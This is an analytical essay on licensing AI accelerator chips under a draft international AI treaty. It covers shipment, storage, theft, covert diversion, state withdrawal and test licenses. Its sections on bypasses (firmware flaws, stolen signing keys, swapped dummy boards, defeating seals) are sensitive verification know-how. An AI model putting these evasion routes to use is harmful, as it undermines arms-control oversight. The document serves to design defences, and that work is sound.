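Unused stored licenses survive a power cut, but the numbering rule in Petrie's 2024 design lets the issuer cancel them. If the owner may have kept license 13, the issuer can sign license 14 with an allowance of one second. The owner restarts the chip, loads license 14, and sends the issuer a signed report that the chip has accepted it, after which license 13 can no longer be used. Each cancellation uses up one or two of the chip's spare fuses, which should be acceptable as long as the chip doesn't move often.

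A sudden move would skip most of these precautions. The draft agreement allows emergency transfers for safety or security reasons, and the owner may report them as soon as practicable. Chips moved out of a flooded data center, for example, would leave without a short last license or a final report. Unplugging them would still erase their current allowance, but any saved licenses would travel with the chips. An issuer of stored licenses should therefore keep the number of unused licenses low at all times, not just before a planned shipment.

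New chips are easier to keep unused, because a chip that has never had a license has no allowance left over. Under the draft agreement, inspectors would also follow every new AI chip from the factory until it is installed in a declared building.

### Chips that travel switched off, and chips that stay powered

In most shipments, the chips would be switched off. Challenge-based licenses are clearly better for these chips, because restarting a chip makes any old license useless. Without a challenge, a stored license keeps working unless it has an expiry date that the chip can reliably check.

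The comparison changes if the chips stay powered on the way.

| | Switched off | Powered but idle |
|---|---|---|
| Stored license (2024 design) | The current allowance is gone; unused licenses still work | The current allowance runs down with each clock cycle; unused licenses still work |
| Challenge-based license (2025 design) | The allowance is gone, and old licenses are useless | The chip keeps its allowance, because the blocks count only operations; a license for the current nonce still works |

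O'Gara and colleagues suggest powering chips throughout a shipment, which they compare to keeping goods refrigerated on the way. Their reason is that electronic safeguards stop working when the power is off, which gives an attacker a chance to tamper with the chip. Continuous power would also help to show that nobody used the chips.

Inspectors can cut the power to erase the chips' allowance and still ship them with their sensors working. They cut the power at the old building, wait for the allowance to disappear, and restore the power before sealing the crates. If the chips store licenses, the issuer has to cancel any unused ones first, because a restarted chip would accept the next license in its memory.

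Only the security electronics would need power, not the whole accelerator. If they used 10 watts per chip, 10,000 chips would need 100 kilowatts, or about 100 megawatt-hours over six weeks. A warehouse could supply that power more easily than a convoy of trucks could. Power interruptions would be a greater difficulty, because each one would look like an attack. If a battery failed in one truck, the inspectors would have to examine the truck's whole load.

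### What a refused license proves

If the issuer's records show that it signed no licenses for a shipment for six weeks, that is good evidence that it gave no permission in that time, but very little evidence that the chips stayed idle. An owner who had bypassed the license check would have had no reason to request a license, so the records would be the same whether the chips sat in their crates or trained a model.

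A chip's own reports may not prove that it stayed unused in transit or storage. Altered firmware might let an owner sign a false report, and a chip that ran for a month without a working meter may have no record of that use. So if a treaty requires proof that the chips were idle, inspectors need evidence from outside the license system.

Seals and cameras are the obvious way to monitor chips in transit and storage. According to figures quoted in the draft agreement, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 surveillance cameras to watch nuclear sites. Licensing gives chip owners a stronger reason to keep seals intact. If the seal on a crate is broken, the issuer can refuse to license any chips inside until inspectors have examined the crate, so the owner risks losing the use of those chips permanently.

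*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests video surveillance at storage sites and in transit, along with inspections of chips that inspectors choose at random by identity number. If an owner had tampered with the 690 chips needed to reach 10^24 operations in six weeks, a random sample of 42 of the 10,000 chips would include at least one tampered chip 95 percent of the time. Longer storage requires a larger sample because fewer chips could do the same work. In six months, about 160 chips would be enough, and inspectors would need to examine about 190.

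Inspecting a sample of chips works only if tampering leaves a mark that the inspectors can find. Drilling into a package probably would, but loading altered firmware may not. An owner could also send dummy boards with copied serial numbers and keep the real accelerators, so each chip should sign a fresh nonce with its device key when it arrives.

A secure enclosure could provide better evidence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an enclosure that wipes the chip's private key if someone tries to open it. A chip opened in transit could no longer sign anything when it arrived. The sensors would again need power for this to work in a crate.

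The chip could also keep a count that its owner can't reset. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a counter that goes up with every clock cycle in which the chip runs without properly signed firmware. Inspectors would read the counter before departure and after arrival, and any increase would be evidence of a bypass. The counter has to be large, because at 1.7 GHz a 32-bit counter would return to zero after two and a half seconds. A 64-bit counter would last more than 300 years. The counter would also have to keep its value through a power cut, and it wouldn't detect an owner who exploited a flaw in the signed firmware without changing it.

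Chips also age physically with use. *Silicon Dating* (2020) reviews circuits that dealers could use to detect second-hand chips sold as new. Special-purpose circuits can reveal use after only a few days, and some reach over 99 percent accuracy after a month of moderate use, but the paper reports no known systems that included them. *Ageing Analysis of Embedded SRAM on a Large-Scale Testbed Using Machine Learning* (2023) uses SRAM, a type of memory that many chips already have, whose contents at start-up shift slightly as the chip ages. It estimates how long a device has been in use, not just whether it has been used.

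Measuring physical wear is an appealing way to check whether chips were used in transit or storage, because an owner can't easily undo the wear. But the accelerators in a shipment may already have run for two or three years. Inspectors would need a measurement from before the trip and a method precise enough to detect, for example, six extra weeks of use. The approach seems more promising for new chips, where any wear beyond that from a short factory test would be suspicious.

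### Continuous power and missing confirmations

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that chips sign records of their work. It suggests protecting those records by keeping the chips powered, so that the records stay in memory until an inspector collects them. Keeping the chips powered could also make hidden use harder.

Before the chips left the old building, an inspector would give each one a password, then ask for it at the new building. A power cut would erase the password, so the right answer would show that the chip had kept power throughout. If the chip's software was genuine, the records would then show whether the chip had done any work. A wrong answer would not show what had happened, though a failed battery would be the most likely explanation.

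The paper's other method restricts a chip unless someone confirms in time that its records have arrived, which makes the confirmation a kind of license. Chips in a warehouse would get no confirmations, so anyone who switched one on would soon find it restricted. How well this prevents training depends on which functions the chip loses and how long it runs before losing them.

The paper also describes a version in which the other side can see licenses but can't refuse them. A few of the owner's chips would approve all license requests, and the other side would monitor all communication with those chips. If someone licensed the shipment in transit, the other side would know at once. This version gives up prevention in exchange for better evidence, and it might suit a government that won't let a rival switch off its data centers. The government would still have to protect the approving chips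 from sabotage, for example by keeping backups in secure places.

### A thief

Theft is the easiest case for licensing to handle. Suppose a gang steals a truck carrying a few hundred accelerators that have no allowance left. The issuer knows which chips were on the truck and refuses to license them. Even if each chip had a week-long license stored on it, the gang would get only about $330 worth of computing from a chip that costs roughly $25,000. The gang could still sell the memory and other parts, so theft might not stop entirely.

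The main danger is that a third party develops and sells a bypass, as happened with NVIDIA's mining limiter. The chips should sign their license requests with a device key, or a dishonest data center could submit a thief's requests as its own. With that precaution, withholding licenses should remove most of the reason to steal chips, without anyone having to find the stolen ones.

### An owner who diverts chips covertly

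An owner who wants to use the chips secretly during the trip and still deliver them has a harder task than a thief. The owner needs a license bypass that works on hundreds of chips and leaves no trace that inspectors might find, and must also repack everything behind convincing seals.

The extra work involves more people, any of whom might disclose it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that whistleblower programs and interviews strengthen technical safeguards because finding flaws or tampering with chips takes staff who could report it.

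The most worrying bypass would be a firmware flaw or a stolen signing key, because the owner could use either without touching the chips' internals and then reinstall the genuine firmware. Sampling would find nothing, so the seals and cameras would be the only real protection, as they would be without licenses. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate the tamper resistance of firmware licensing as low, so inspectors should plan on such a bypass.

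Delays are another weakness. A truck that arrives two weeks late may have broken down or stopped at a secret data center. If the chips have no leftover allowance and the license check is intact, the issuer doesn't need to know which, because it can wait until the chips are counted before signing a license. Withholding helps most against a covert owner in these cases, because the issuer treats honest and dishonest delays the same way and nobody has to prove an accusation.

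Licensing and physical monitoring work much better together than either does alone, because an owner who wants to use the chips has to both bypass the licensing and get past the seals. But the two aren't fully independent, since an owner who has weeks alone with the crates can use the time to work on both.

### A state that leaves the agreement

A state that owns the chips and leaves the agreement can openly stop the trucks, expel the inspectors and start work on bypassing the license check. Refusing licenses then prevents use only until the state finds a bypass. If that took three months, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 operations about four months after the state seized them, compared with one month if they needed no licenses.

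Other countries could use those three months to negotiate, impose sanctions or prepare to disable the chips by other means. The delay is still short compared with the draft agreement's estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild its AI infrastructure if the parties had dismantled their chips and chip factories. The agreement lets chips survive on the reasoning that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would probably be enough. Licensing could support that approach, but it can't replace the willingness to enforce the rules.

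A state that planned to leave the licensing arrangement would also be unlikely to begin by shipping its chips, because switching them off for packing erases their allowance. It would do better to leave just after a renewal, with every chip running in its data center. If each chip had seven days of allowance, the state could start training immediately while it worked on a bypass. So chips in transit may be safer than chips that stay where they are, and the size of the everyday allowance matters more against a state than anything the issuer does before a shipment.

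### Older chips in the same warehouse

Withholding a license does not stop a chip that lacks the licensing mechanism from running. If 690 of the 10,000 accelerators in a shipment are older models without the mechanism, their owner could perform 10^24 operations on them in six weeks without bypassing any licenses. The safety of a mixed shipment therefore depends on how well these older chips are monitored.

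Replacing existing chips would be expensive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-center chips in 2023 alone, and puts the cost of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion, or $30,000 each. The draft agreement expresses optimism that, after some years of research, owners could add security mechanisms to existing chips within one to two years, provided inspectors were already tracking the chips. A firmware update might be quicker but would give weaker protection.

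Until then, older chips need physical controls. If inspectors can't tell what a declared data center is doing, the draft agreement requires its owner to switch off the chips and let inspectors or approved equipment check continually that the chips stay off. In a warehouse, this could mean cameras, guards and a limit on the building's power supply. Ten thousand H100s need about 7 megawatts at full load for the chips alone, so a building with a 200-kilowatt connection could run fewer than 300 of them. Guards would still have to prevent the owner from moving the chips somewhere else.

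Small numbers of missing chips matter less. The draft agreement lets owners keep up to the equivalent of 16 H100s outside declared buildings, since that many chips would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations. The danger is that many small lots go missing and end up in the same place. Inspectors would probably do best to move older chips in separate shipments with closer surveillance and reserve the lighter procedure for chips that need licenses.

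### Licenses for testing and repair

Honest owners and manufacturers also need to run chips before the chips have a normal license. In Petrie's 2025 design, every security block starts with no allowance, so the factory couldn't fully test a new chip without licensing it first. An owner would want to test the chips again after shipping, and a repair shop has to run a faulty chip to diagnose it.

These test licenses have to be small. The table shows what each length would allow if someone misused the licenses for all 10,000 chips:

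| Test license per chip | Operations by 10,000 chips |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2.4 × 10^21 |
| 1 hour | 1.4 × 10^22 |
| 2 days | 6.9 × 10^23 |

Ten minutes should be enough to find chips that broke on the way, and the total stays well below the level at which the draft agreement requires approval. A two-day test at full load would be a serious risk in an unmonitored warehouse, so the owner should run it at the new building, after the inspectors have counted the chips.

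Each test license should be valid for only one chip or one nonce, like any other license, because anyone with a copy of a general test license could run every chip in the shipment. This would be less convenient for a repair shop, which would have to contact the issuer for every faulty chip. If 5 percent of 10,000 chips failed each year, the shop would need licenses for about ten chips a week.

An owner could also divert working chips by declaring a few hundred of them broken and keeping them in a back room. To prevent this, the draft agreement counts broken chips as working ones until officials certify their destruction, and it bans the sale of their parts without permission. Licensing would help, since a chip listed as broken would get no license beyond a short test. But the owner could still try to bypass the licensing, and would have far longer than six weeks to do it.
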